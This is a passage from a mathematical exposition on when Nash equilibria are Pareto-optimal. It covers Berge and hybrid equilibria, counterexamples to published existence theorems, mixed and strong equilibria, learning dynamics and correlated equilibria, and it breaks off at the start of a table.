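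−λ₁ + 4λ₂ ≤ 0 and 4λ₁ − λ₂ ≤ 0.

The first inequality requires λ₁ ≥ 4λ₂ and the second requires λ₂ ≥ 4λ₁, so both hold only if the weights are zero. By Dubey's theorem, at least one player is at a vertex in any Pareto-optimal equilibrium of a generic game. The prisoner's dilemma shows that an equilibrium can have both players at a vertex and still not be Pareto-optimal.

The total payoff is 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq, which rises from 2 at mutual defection to 6 at mutual cooperation. The price of anarchy is therefore 3, compared with 1.13 in the duopoly.

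Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium if we treat p and q as pure strategies in a game with infinitely many of them and let the players randomise over these numbers as well. The payoffs are linear in each player's own number and the players draw independently, so only the average values of p and q affect the expected payoffs.

### An equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates

The narrow reading compares equilibria only with each other. On that reading, the existence claim is true for every game that meets the conditions of Glicksberg's theorem. The first section sketches the proof.

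With infinitely many pure strategies, the proof requires a notion of convergence for probability distributions. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to a limit if the average of every continuous function under these distributions tends to its average under the limit. Over a compact strategy set, every sequence of distributions has a weakly convergent subsequence. The set of mixed profiles is therefore compact.

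Glicksberg's theorem provides at least one equilibrium. To see that the equilibria form a closed set, take a sequence of equilibria νᵏ that converges weakly to a profile ν. For every player i and every pure strategy s,

Uᵢ(νᵏ) ≥ Uᵢ(s, ν₋ᵢᵏ).

Both sides are averages of continuous functions, so both converge, and the inequality still holds for ν. No pure deviation from ν therefore raises the deviating player's payoff. The payoff from a mixed deviation is an average of the payoffs from pure deviations, so no mixed deviation raises it either, and ν is an equilibrium. The set of equilibria is thus a closed subset of a compact set, so it is compact as well as non-empty.

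For any positive weights on the players, the weighted sum of expected payoffs is continuous, so it has a maximum on the set of equilibria. By the earlier argument about weighted sums, no other equilibrium dominates one that attains this maximum.

Zhukovskiy, Zhukovskaya and Mukhina (2023), in *A New Approach To Optimal Solutions Of Noncooperative Games*, call such a profile a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, and they too derive its existence from the compactness of the set of equilibria. They also give a game in which the comparison does some work. Two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ from −1 to 1, and player i's payoff is

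−xᵢ² + 2x₁x₂.

Each player's best reply is to copy the other, so every profile (α, α) is an equilibrium, with a payoff of α² to each. The equilibrium (0, 0) gives each player 0, while (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give each player 1. These last two are undominated among equilibria, and they are also Pareto-optimal in the wide sense because the total payoff, 4x₁x₂ − x₁² − x₂², never exceeds 2.

The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, so no other equilibrium can dominate it. Mutual defection is therefore a Pareto–Nash equilibrium under the narrow definition, even though both players would do better by cooperating. The compactness argument confirms the narrow claim in the 2016 abstract by Zhukovskiy and Kudryavtsev, which also mentions sufficient conditions for pure strategies that use "Germeier convolutions of the payoff functions". In later papers, members of the same group used these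 convolutions to argue for a far stronger conclusion.

### Berge equilibrium

The stronger conclusion involves a second kind of equilibrium. A profile x* is a Berge equilibrium if, for every player i and every combination x₋ᵢ of the others' strategies,

uᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ).

At a Berge equilibrium, the other players' strategies jointly give each player the highest payoff possible, given that player's own strategy. Nash equilibrium instead requires each player's own strategy to maximize that player's payoff, given the others' strategies.

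The idea comes from a 1957 book by the French mathematician Claude Berge, and Vladislav Zhukovskiy gave it this form in 1985. Kudryavtsev and Malkov (2021), in *Weak Berge Equilibrium in Finite Three-person Games*, suggest that a hostile review by Martin Shubik led Berge to leave game theory for other parts of mathematics. They describe the concept as a version of the Golden Rule and credit it with solving the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, player 1's payoff rises with q at a rate of 4 − p, which is at least 3, so player 2 maximizes player 1's payoff by cooperating with certainty. The same holds with the roles reversed, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium.

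Every finite two-player game has a Berge equilibrium. As Pykacz, Bytner and Frąckiewicz (2019) explain in *Example of a Finite Game with No Berge Equilibria at All*, the Berge equilibria of such a game are the Nash equilibria of the game with the two players' payoff functions swapped, and Nash's theorem guarantees that the swapped game has at least one.

The same exchange shows that Berge equilibrium does not guarantee efficiency. Pykacz and colleagues write that it generally gives players higher payoffs than Nash equilibrium, but the opposite can happen. Suppose player 1's payoff is 1 + 4p − q − pq and player 2's is 1 + 4q − p − pq. Each player's "cooperation" then raises their own payoff and lowers the other's by less. In the Nash equilibrium both players cooperate and get 3 each, while in the Berge equilibrium, where each maximizes the other's payoff, neither cooperates and they get 1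 each.

A Berge equilibrium can also leave a player with less than that player could secure alone. Suppose strategy b gives player 1 a payoff of 3 whatever player 2 does, while strategy a gives player 1 either 1 or 0, depending on player 2's choice. Player 2 gets 1 if player 1 chooses a and 0 otherwise. It is a Berge equilibrium for player 1 to choose a and player 2 to choose the strategy that then gives player 1 a payoff of 1, even though player 1 gives up 2 units so that player 2 can gain 1.

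### The hybrid equilibrium theorem

Kudryavtsev, Zhukovskiy and Zhukovskaya (2019), in *Hybrid Equilibrium in N-person Games*, define a hybrid equilibrium as a profile that is a Nash equilibrium, a Berge equilibrium and Pareto-optimal. They doubt that many games have one in pure strategies, but they claim as their main theorem that one exists in mixed strategies whenever the strategy sets are convex and compact and the payoffs are continuous. Zhukovskiy, Zhukovskaya and Smirnova (2023), in *Synthesis of equilibrium*, repeat the theorem with the same proof and extend it to games with uncertain payoffs.

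Both papers use "Pareto-optimal" in more than one sense. In the introductions, it means that a profile is Pareto-maximal with respect to the other equilibria. *Synthesis of equilibrium* formally defines it by comparing the profile with every mixed profile. The proof makes the same comparison and is meant to show that the profile has the highest total payoff of all.

The prisoner's dilemma refutes the theorem on either reading. Its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and its only Berge equilibrium is mutual cooperation. No profile is both, so the refutation does not depend on Pareto optimality.

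Immediately after the proof, Kudryavtsev and colleagues remark that bimatrix games do not satisfy the conditions of the theorem. A bimatrix game is a two-player game with finitely many pure strategies, like the dilemma in its original form, and a finite set with more than one point is not convex. But the dilemma still refutes the theorem if the players choose the numbers p and q directly. Each strategy set is then the interval from 0 to 1, which is convex and compact, and the payoffs are continuous. As shown above, randomising over these numbers adds nothing, so the two equilibria do not change. *Synthesis of equilibrium* omits the remark about bimatrix games.

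### A valid argument for pure strategies

The proof starts from a sound idea. Take two complete profiles, x and z, and think of z as a proposal and x as a source of objections to it. Three kinds of objection are possible. Player i might gain by switching alone from zᵢ to xᵢ. Player i might gain if everyone else switched to x while player i stayed at zᵢ. And the total payoff might be higher at x than at z. The corresponding gains are

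uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z),
uᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z),
Σ uⱼ(x) − Σ uⱼ(z).

With n players there are 2n + 1 such gains: n of the first kind, n of the second and one of the third. The Germeier convolution ψ(x, z) is the largest of them. It is named after Yuri Germeier, who wrote a 1971 textbook on operations research. If ψ(x, z) is zero or less for every x, none of the gains is positive, so z is a Nash equilibrium, a Berge equilibrium and a maximiser of total payoff. Because z maximises total payoff, it is also Pareto-optimal.

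To look for such a z, set up an auxiliary game between two new players. The maximiser chooses x to make ψ large, and the minimiser chooses z to make it small. A saddle point of this game is a pair (x⁰, z*) from which neither can improve:

ψ(x, z*) ≤ ψ(x⁰, z*) ≤ ψ(x⁰, z) for all x and z.

Suppose a saddle point exists. The right-hand inequality holds for every z, including z = x⁰. Since a profile offers no gain over itself, ψ(x⁰, x⁰) = 0, so ψ(x⁰, z*) ≤ 0. The left-hand inequality then gives ψ(x, z*) ≤ 0 for every x, so z* is a hybrid equilibrium.

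This argument is correct, and the copying game of the previous pages illustrates it. At z* = (1, 1), neither player would gain from their own move or the other's, and the total payoff is at its maximum of 2. The pair x⁰ = z* = (1, 1) is a saddle point.

Conversely, if z* passes all the tests, then (z*, z*) is a saddle point. No x raises ψ above 0 against z*, and since the total payoff at z* is at least as large as at any z, no z brings ψ(z*, z) below 0. A saddle point in pure strategies therefore exists exactly when some profile is both a Nash and a Berge equilibrium and maximises total payoff. The convolution can be used to search for such a profile, but it gives no reason to expect that one exists.

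*A New Approach To Optimal Solutions Of Noncooperative Games* uses a shorter convolution, without the gains of the second kind, as a sufficient condition for a Pareto–Nash equilibrium. That theorem is also correct, but its condition is much stronger than necessary. It requires an equilibrium with the highest total payoff of all profiles, while a Pareto–Nash equilibrium only has to be undominated by other equilibria. The condition fails in the prisoner's dilemma, although mutual defection is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium.

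### Why the proof fails in mixed strategies

Kudryavtsev and colleagues let the two auxiliary players randomise so that every game has a saddle point. The maximiser draws x from a distribution μ, the minimiser independently draws z from a distribution ν, and the payoff is the average of ψ(x, z), written ψ(μ, ν). Since ψ is continuous, Glicksberg's theorem gives a saddle point (μ⁰, ν*). The proof then repeats the earlier step, setting ν equal to μ⁰, and concludes that ψ(μ⁰, μ⁰) = 0.

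That conclusion is wrong. The convolution is zero when both arguments are the same profile. But two independent draws from the same distribution are usually different profiles, and ψ need not be zero for those.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the error. The table gives ψ(x, z) for the four pure profiles, using only each player's gain from switching alone and the gain in total payoff. The maximiser chooses the row and the minimiser chooses the column. "CD" means that player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects.

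| x \ z | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **CD** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **DC** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **DD** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top right corner, where the entry is 4, the proposal is DD. A player who switched alone to cooperation would lose 1, but if both switched, the total payoff would rise from 2 to 6. In the bottom left corner, the proposal is CC. Either player would gain 2 by switching alone to defection, but if both switched, the total would fall.

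The pure-strategy argument uses the zeros on the diagonal. But this auxiliary game has value 1, meaning that the maximiser can guarantee an average payoff of 1 and the minimiser can prevent a higher one. If the minimiser chooses CD, no row yields more than 1. If the maximiser chooses CC with probability 1/3 and DD with probability 2/3, the averages in the four columns are 4/3, 1, 1 and 4/3, so the maximiser averages at least 1.

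Now draw both x and z independently from the maximiser's distribution. They are CC and DD, in that order, with probability 2/9, and DD and CC with probability 2/9. Otherwise they coincide. The average is

2/9 × 4 + 2/9 × 2 = 4/3,

where the proof requires 0. The minimiser's choice of CD would be a hybrid equilibrium if the proof were correct, but player 1 can raise a payoff of 0 to 1 by defecting.

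The theorem covers games with convex strategy sets, so the check should also include proposals z = (p, q) between the four corners. It gives the same value. Suppose that q ≤ p, since the other case is symmetric. Then ψ(CC, z) = 4 − 3p − 3q + 2pq and ψ(DD, z) = p + pq. With probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the maximiser's average is

1 + (1 − p − 3q + 4pq)/3.

For a fixed q the bracket is linear in p, so its smallest value is at one end of the range from q to 1. It equals (1 − 2q)² at p = q and q at p = 1. Neither is negative, so the maximiser still gets at least 1. The minimiser can still choose CD, and then each gain is linear in each coordinate of x, so it is largest at one of the corners, where the table shows that it never exceeds 1. The full convolution also includes the Berge gains. Adding terms cannot lower a maximum, so the value of the full auxiliary game is also at least 1.

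The gain in total payoff from z to x is the negative of the gain from x to z, so ψ(x, z) + ψ(z, x) is at least zero. The average of ψ over two independent draws from the same distribution is therefore never negative, and neither is the value of the auxiliary game. The theorem would follow if that value were also never positive, but the faulty step assumes this without proving it.

**Correlated choices.** A second gap is that both papers use only independent mixtures as strategies in the auxiliary game, just as players randomise independently in the original game. Glicksberg's theorem instead gives each auxiliary player a distribution over whole profiles, in which the original players' choices can be correlated.

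Independent mixtures do not form a convex set. CC and DD are both trivially independent profiles, but an equal mixture of them is not independent, because the two players always match, whereas two players tossing separate coins would play CD a quarter of the time. In the table, the maximiser can guarantee 1 only by putting a probability between 1/4 and 1/2 on CC and the rest on DD, and every such distribution is correlated. If both auxiliary players had to use independent mixtures, the minimiser could still hold the maximiser to 1, but the maximiser could no longer guarantee 1, so there would be no saddle point.

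**Averages and maxima.** The proof can't be repaired by averaging each gain over x and z first and then taking the largest average. For an independent mixture this new function is zero whenever μ = ν, as the proof requires, because replacing part of a mixture with an identical part has no effect. But it may have no saddle point, because the largest of several linear functions is convex, and a saddle-point theorem needs the maximiser's payoff to be concave, or at least quasi-concave, in the maximiser's own choice. The original function, which averages the largest gain, has a saddle point but the wrong value when μ = ν.

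Novikova and Pospelova (2019), in *Mixed Strategies in Vector Optimization and Germeier's Convolution*, study a related difficulty in simple problems with two objectives. They show that averaging a Germeier convolution over mixed strategies gives different results from a linear convolution, which is a weighted sum. With a linear convolution, averaging before or after taking the weighted sum gives the same result.

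*Synthesis of equilibrium* also contains a smaller error. The proof derives the Nash property for μ⁰ and the other two properties for ν*, then attributes all three to ν*. This would be easy to fix if the value of the auxiliary game were zero, because the inequalities for ν* would then include the Nash property.

### Games with no Berge equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma has a Nash equilibrium and a Berge equilibrium, but at different strategy profiles. A three-player game may have no Berge equilibrium. Pykacz and colleagues prove this with a game in which each player has two strategies. Their payoff tables amount to a rule that each player must give one point to one of the other two.

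No player's choice affects their own payoff, so every profile is a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs always total 3, so every profile is also Pareto-optimal. But at a Berge equilibrium each player would have to receive the most that the others could give, which is 2 points. Three players cannot receive 2 points each when there are only 3 points to give, so the game has no Berge equilibrium. This is also true in mixed strategies, because the expected total is still 3.

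The example contradicts a theorem in *The Existence of Berge Equilibrium* (Zhukovskiy, Makarkina and Belskih, 2018), which states that every three-player game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has a Berge equilibrium in mixed strategies. A finite set is compact and any function on it is continuous, so the points game meets both conditions. It would still be a counterexample if the theorem required convex strategy sets, because each player's strategy could be the probability of giving the point to one player rather than the other.

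Their proof uses a convolution of the Berge gains alone and contains the same mistake about independent draws. In the points game, the value of the auxiliary game is again 1. The minimiser can propose that the players pass the points in a circle, which gives everyone 1, and no other profile raises any player's score by more than 1. The maximiser can choose with equal probability among the six profiles in which the players get 2, 1 and 0 in some order. This yields exactly 1 against a circle and an average of 7/6 against any of the six.

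The 2018 preprint by Pykacz and colleagues mentions a 2014 existence theorem by Zhukovskiy and others. It describes the theorem as holding "with additional constraints" and says only that it cannot extend to finite games. The published version omits this passage and calls the conditions for existence for more than two players an open problem.

Kudryavtsev, one of the three people who stated the hybrid theorem, has since accepted the counterexample. He and Malkov reproduce the points game and agree that a finite game with three or more players may have no Berge equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. They explain that if two players want opposite things, a third cannot do what is best for both. Two years later, *Synthesis of equilibrium* nevertheless repeated the claim that a Berge equilibrium in mixed strategies exists whenever the strategy sets are convex and compact and the payoffs are continuous.

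Kudryavtsev and Malkov propose a weaker concept in its place, the weak Berge equilibrium, at which no player can help one of the others by changing their own strategy without harming another. Every finite game has one in mixed strategies. The proof uses a new game in which each player's payoff is the sum of the other players' original payoffs. This game has a Nash equilibrium, at which each player's strategy maximises that sum given the others' strategies, so changing it cannot help one of the others without harming another. In the points game, every profile is a weak Berge equilibrium, because a player who redirects a point always takes it from somebody.

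The hybrid theorem is still false under the weaker concept. With two players the weaker and original concepts coincide, so the prisoner's dilemma remains a counterexample. A three-player game that Kudryavtsev and Malkov work through is another counterexample. Three drivers are stuck in a snowdrift, and each chooses whether to dig or wait. If anybody digs, all three get out and gain 4 each, but the diggers split a loss of 6 equally. If nobody digs, they all get 0.

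| Other drivers who dig | Payoff from digging | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Waiting gives a driver a higher payoff in every row, so the only Nash equilibrium is for all three to wait, with a payoff of 0 each. But a driver who digs always raises the total payoff of the other two: from 0 to 8 if neither of them digs, from 2 to 5 if one does, and from 2 to 4 if both do. All three therefore dig in the auxiliary game. That profile is both a Berge equilibrium and a weak Berge equilibrium, and it gives each driver 2. It is also Pareto-optimal, because the total payoff is 6 whenever anybody digs and 0 otherwise. The Nash equilibrium is not even a weak Berge equilibrium, because any one driver could raise the payoffs of both others by starting to dig.

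## Matching pennies and battle of the sexes: when a mixed equilibrium is Pareto-optimal

In the duopoly and the prisoner's dilemma, neither player randomises in equilibrium. In many other games the players have to, and whether the resulting equilibrium is Pareto-optimal depends on how their interests conflict.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. If p and q are the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads, the expected payoffs are

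u₁ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and u₂ = −(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If q were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads, and player 2 would do best to always show tails. So q cannot be above 1/2 in equilibrium. Similar reasoning rules out every profile except p = q = 1/2, where both players have an expected payoff of 0.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game. The payoffs add up to zero at every profile, so one player can gain only if the other loses. Every profile is therefore Pareto-optimal, including the equilibrium. The same is true of any game whose payoffs have a fixed total, such as the points game in the previous section.

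Battle of the sexes is a coordination game, in which the players want their choices to match. A couple would like to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers event A and player 2 prefers event B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has two pure equilibria, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. Both are Pareto-optimal because their total payoff, 3, is the highest possible. There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let p and q now be the probabilities that players 1 and 2, respectively, choose A. Player 1 gets 2q from A and 1 − q from B, and is willing to randomise only if q = 1/3. Player 2 gets p from A and 2(1 − p) from B, so p must be 2/3. Each player then expects 2/3, which is less than they would get in either pure equilibrium.

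Both pure equilibria therefore dominate the mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite event with probability 2/3, and they miss each other with probability 5/9. They would do better if each tossed a fair coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 3/4, although that is not an equilibrium.

### Strategic equivalence

Giving each player in matching pennies a bonus of 3 whenever the other player shows heads makes the equilibrium Pareto-inefficient without changing either player's incentives.

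| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 4, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Tails** | 2, 1 | 1, −1 |

Neither player can affect their own bonus, so the best replies are the same as before and the only equilibrium is still p = q = 1/2. Each player's expected payoff there is 1.5, the average bonus. But if both showed heads, player 1 would get 4 and player 2 would get 2, so the equilibrium is no longer even weakly Pareto-optimal.

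Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs in the two games differ only by a term that does not depend on that player's own strategy. Adding such a term leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but can change which profiles are Pareto-optimal (see the first section), so no theorem based only on incentives can prove that an equilibrium is Pareto-optimal.

### A test for two-by-two games

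For games with two players and two strategies each, four numbers settle the question. Suppose there is an equilibrium (p*, q*) in which both players randomise, and write x = p − p* and y = q − q* for the departures from it. Player 1 is indifferent between the two strategies when y = 0, and player 2 is indifferent when x = 0, so the payoffs must have the form

u₁ = u₁* + αy + axy,
u₂ = u₂* + βx + bxy,

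where u₁* and u₂* are the equilibrium payoffs. The numbers α and β are the externalities at the equilibrium: α is the effect of player 2's strategy on player 1, and β is the effect of player 1's strategy on player 2. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each player's incentive responds to the other's choice. Assume that neither a nor b is zero, since otherwise one player would never care which strategy they used.

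If α and β are both nonzero, small moves can help both players, as in the duopoly. If only β is nonzero, player 2 gains when x has the sign of β and y is small, and the players can choose the sign of y so that axy is positive and player 1 gains too. The same argument applies when only α is nonzero. A Pareto-optimal mixed equilibrium therefore requires both externalities to be zero. The players' gains are then axy and bxy. If a and b have opposite signs, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. If they have the same sign, both players gain whenever axy is positive.

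| Game | α | β | a | b | Is the mixed equilibrium Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | Yes |
| Matching pennies with the bonus | 3 | 3 | 4 | −4 | No |
| Battle of the sexes | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Both players win 1 if the coins match and lose 1 if not | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | No |

The last game passes the derivative test from the section on the duopoly because both externalities are zero, but its mixed equilibrium is inefficient. Almost any change in the payoffs of matching pennies makes α or β nonzero. This is consistent with Dubey's theorem that at least one player uses a pure strategy in any Pareto-optimal equilibrium of a generic finite game. Small changes in the payoffs don't affect the signs of a and b, which are the same in all strategically equivalent games.

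### Equilibria that players can learn

The signs of a and b also determine whether players can learn a mixed equilibrium by repeating the game. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, Geelon So and Yi-An Ma study players who know only their own payoffs and gradually adjust their strategies to raise them. In each round, every player computes a smoothed best reply and moves a fraction η of the way towards it. The smoothed best reply maximises the player's expected payoff minus βh, where β is now a positive number and h is a strictly convex penalty that discourages the player from choosing any strategy with certainty. A smaller β brings the smoothed best reply closer to an exact one.

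With the usual penalty, which is based on entropy, player 1's smoothed best reply in matching pennies is to show heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4y/β)). Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the players' departures from it by the complex numbers 1 − η ± iη/β, whose size is

√((1 − η)² + η²/β²).

Departures from the equilibrium shrink if this is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. For β = 0.1, it is about 0.995 when η = 0.01, so the players spiral slowly in towards the equilibrium. When η = 0.05, it is about 1.07, and they spiral away. Smaller steps therefore stabilise matching pennies, but not the mixed equilibrium of battle of the sexes, where the multipliers are close to 1 − η ± 2η/(3β). For small β, one of these is above 1 whatever η is, and the players drift towards one of the pure equilibria.

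The general condition, uniform stability, uses a matrix J with one block for each pair of players. The block for players i and j contains the second derivatives of uᵢ with respect to i's strategy and j's strategy. In a two-by-two game, the rows of J are (0, a) and (b, 0). An equilibrium is uniformly stable if all the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are purely imaginary (zero included) for every positive definite matrix H that has one block per player and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues show whether small departures from the equilibrium grow, shrink or rotate around it. H represents how the players learn, since they may learn in different ways and don't know how the others do. In a two-by-two game, the eigenvalues are the square roots of a positive multiple of ab. They are purely imaginary in matching pennies, where ab is negative, and real in battle of the sexes, where ab is positive.

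A mixed equilibrium can be at most neutrally stable. Each player's payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of J are zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. If departures from the equilibrium shrank in one direction, they would have to grow in another.

**Strategic Pareto optimality.** To remove the part of the payoff that a player cannot influence, So and Ma define player i's strategic component at an equilibrium x* as

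ũᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ).

This is what player i gains by using xᵢ instead of the equilibrium strategy when the others use x₋ᵢ. The equilibrium is strategically Pareto-optimal if it is weakly Pareto-optimal for these components. Since all the components are zero at the equilibrium, this means that no profile makes them all positive.

In matching pennies, with or without the bonus, the components are 4xy and −4xy. They are never both positive, so the equilibrium is strategically Pareto-optimal. In battle of the sexes, both components equal

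3(p − 2/3)(q − 1/3).

Both components are positive if both players choose A more often than in the mixed equilibrium, or if both choose B more often. The mixed equilibrium is therefore not strategically Pareto-optimal.

The main theorem applies to any finite game with an equilibrium in which every player plays every pure strategy with positive probability. If J satisfies the stability condition at the equilibrium and at every nearby profile, the equilibrium is strategically Pareto-optimal among nearby profiles. The proof uses the fact that nonzero imaginary eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs iλ and −iλ, whose product is λ². This implies that certain determinants formed from −J cannot be negative. A 1973 theorem of Moré and Rheinboldt then shows that, at every nearby profile, at least one player has a strategic component of zero or less. In a two-by-two game the only relevant determinant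 is −ab, and the conclusion holds for all profiles.

So and Ma also prove that players who start close enough to a unique equilibrium of this kind can learn it to any desired accuracy. With a smaller β, the players settle closer to the exact equilibrium, but η has to shrink roughly in proportion to β², which slows learning. The error after T rounds is of order 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. So and Ma extend the convergence result to equilibria in which players leave some strategies unused, provided those strategies are strictly worse than the ones they use. If an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, then for some choice of penalties, no step size makes the learning stable once β is small.

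### What strategic Pareto optimality leaves out

Players who learn the equilibrium of matching pennies with the bonus get 1.5 each, although they could get 4 and 2. The theorem allows this kind of waste. So and Ma write in their abstract that their form of collective rationality rules out the kind of behaviour seen in the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection is strategically Pareto-optimal. The dilemma's strategic components are −p − pq and −q − pq, where p and q are the probabilities of cooperating. Both are at most zero, and both equal zero when the players defect. All the waste in the dilemma comes from the terms 4q and 4p in the players' payoffs, which the strategic components leave out.

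Uniform stability is also rare with more than two players. If three players have two strategies each, J is a real three-by-three matrix, so it has at least one real eigenvalue. Uniform stability requires every eigenvalue to be purely imaginary, so this one must be 0. The determinant of J is then zero, and almost any change in the payoffs would make it nonzero.

In their introduction, So and Ma say that the converse holds too: an equilibrium that is not uniformly stable cannot be strategically Pareto-optimal. They do not prove this, and a three-player version of matching pennies is a counterexample. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each wins 1 on success and loses 1 on failure. Write x, y and z for each player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails. The payoffs are then

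xy, yz and −zx,

and x = y = z = 0 is an equilibrium. If the first two payoffs are positive, x, y and z all have the same sign, so the third is negative. The players can therefore never all gain. But the eigenvalues of J are −1 and 1/2 ± i√3/2, which are not purely imaginary.

With two players, the two properties coincide. Apart from degenerate games in which one player's strategic component is always zero, a fully mixed equilibrium has either property exactly when one player's strategic component is a negative multiple of the other's. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial (1978) called such games strategically zero-sum and proved that they are the two-player games in which no coarse correlated equilibrium can improve on a fully mixed equilibrium. Matching pennies with the bonus is an example, since every coarse correlated equilibrium gives each player 1.5. Ilan Adler, Constantinos Daskalakis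 and Christos Papadimitriou (2009) proved that if every joint change of mixed strategies that helps one player hurts the other, the game is zero-sum once the players' payoffs are suitably rescaled and shifted. So and Ma describe their theorem as a generalisation of these results to more players.

### Joint deviations and payoffs on a line

With two players, a strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is also weakly Pareto-optimal. The usual existence conditions do not guarantee one, and the prisoner's dilemma has none.

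*On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium* (Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm, 2013) points out that a strong equilibrium of a two-player game can be mixed only if the payoffs in all the cells that the players reach with positive probability lie on one straight line, when player 1's payoff is plotted on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis. Matching pennies meets this condition because its only points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The mixed equilibrium of battle of the sexes does not, because the points (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0) form a triangle.

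*Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* gives a fuller proof. As in the two-by-two case, Pareto optimality normally requires that neither player can change the other's payoff by moving alone from the equilibrium. If player 1 switches to one of the pure strategies in the equilibrium mixture while player 2 keeps to the equilibrium strategy, both payoffs stay the same. The equilibrium point is therefore an average of the points in that row of the table, with positive weight on each.

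If the points in the row did not lie on a line, they would span a polygon with the equilibrium point in its interior. Player 2 could reach any point of the polygon by changing the mixture, including points that are better for both players. So the points in each row, and likewise in each column, must lie on a line through the equilibrium point. One can then show that all these lines are the same. The common line slopes downwards, unless one player gets the same payoff in every cell the players reach, in which case it is horizontal or vertical.

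Payoffs chosen at random almost never lie on a line, so the two-player games that have a mixed strong equilibrium form a set of measure zero.

Gatti and colleagues also stated a version for more players. They claimed that with three players, the payoffs must lie on a plane, and correlated play cannot improve on the Pareto-optimal payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently. Two years later, *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, by Gatti, Sandholm and two others, gave a counterexample. Its payoff tables describe a game in which three players each show heads or tails.

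- If all three match, player 1 gets 2.
- If player 2 is the odd one out, player 2 gets 2.
- If player 1 is the odd one out, player 3 gets 2.
- If player 3 is the odd one out, nobody gets anything.

When all three toss fair coins, each expects 1/2, and this is an equilibrium. With x, y and z defined as before, the players' gains relative to 1/2 are

(xy + yz + zx)/2, (−xy − yz + zx)/2 and (−xy + yz − zx)/2.

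If two players deviate while the third keeps tossing a fair coin, only one of the products xy, yz and zx remains. It has opposite signs in the two deviating players' payoffs, so one loses what the other gains. Suppose instead that all three deviate and nobody loses. Adding the gains in pairs shows that zx and yz cannot be negative and xy cannot be positive, so the product of all three is at most zero. But that product is (xyz)², so at least one of x, y and z must be zero. Only one of xy, yz and zx can then be nonzero, and if it were, at least one player would gain and at least one other would lose. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-optimal as well as strong, but the four payoff points (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0) do not lie on a plane.

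The authors call this example generic, but that conflicts with another theorem in the same paper, which shows that for any number of players, mixed equilibria that withstand joint moves by pairs of players exist only in a set of games of measure zero.

### What correlated play adds

All three players can do better if a mediator chooses with equal probability among the six outcomes in which somebody gets paid, and privately tells each player which side to show. Each player then expects 2/3 instead of 1/2. Nobody gains by disobeying, because after either recommendation a player expects 2/3 whether they obey or not. This correlated equilibrium dominates the Nash equilibrium, which is Pareto-optimal among independent mixtures but not when correlated choices are also feasible.

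Formally, let μ(s) be the probability that the mediator recommends the pure profile s. Then μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of pure strategies sᵢ and tᵢ,

Σ μ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' pure strategies. A player told to use sᵢ cannot gain, on average, by using tᵢ instead.

In battle of the sexes, the couple can toss one coin that both of them see and go to A on heads and B on tails. Each then has an expected payoff of 3/2. If they randomise independently, going to A with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are equal only when p + q = 1, and each is then 3p(1 − p), which is at most 3/4.

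*The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points* (Tu and Juang, 2017) compares the payoffs that players can reach by independent and by correlated mixing. Correlated mixing can reach every weighted average of the payoffs in the table. In battle of the sexes, these averages form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Independent mixing reaches only part of the triangle, a boomerang with tips at (2, 1) and (1, 2). Tu and Juang prove that the two regions always have the same supporting lines, or supporting hyperplanes with more players, and that each of these passes through the payoffs of at least one pure profile. So for any weights on the players' payoffs, some pure profile achieves the highest weighted sum. Correlation cannot raise that maximum, but it can let the players divide the gains more evenly.

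Matching pennies has only one correlated equilibrium, its Nash equilibrium. Adding the bonus does not change this, because the bonus cancels in the inequality above. A mediator who can only make recommendations therefore cannot help the players reach the payoffs of 4 and 2.

**Improving on a mixed equilibrium.** In *Extreme Equilibria*, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) ask when some correlated equilibrium is better than a given Nash equilibrium. They begin with a version of Robert Aumann's two-player game in which each player either holds firm or yields.

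| | Hold | Yield |
|---|---|---|
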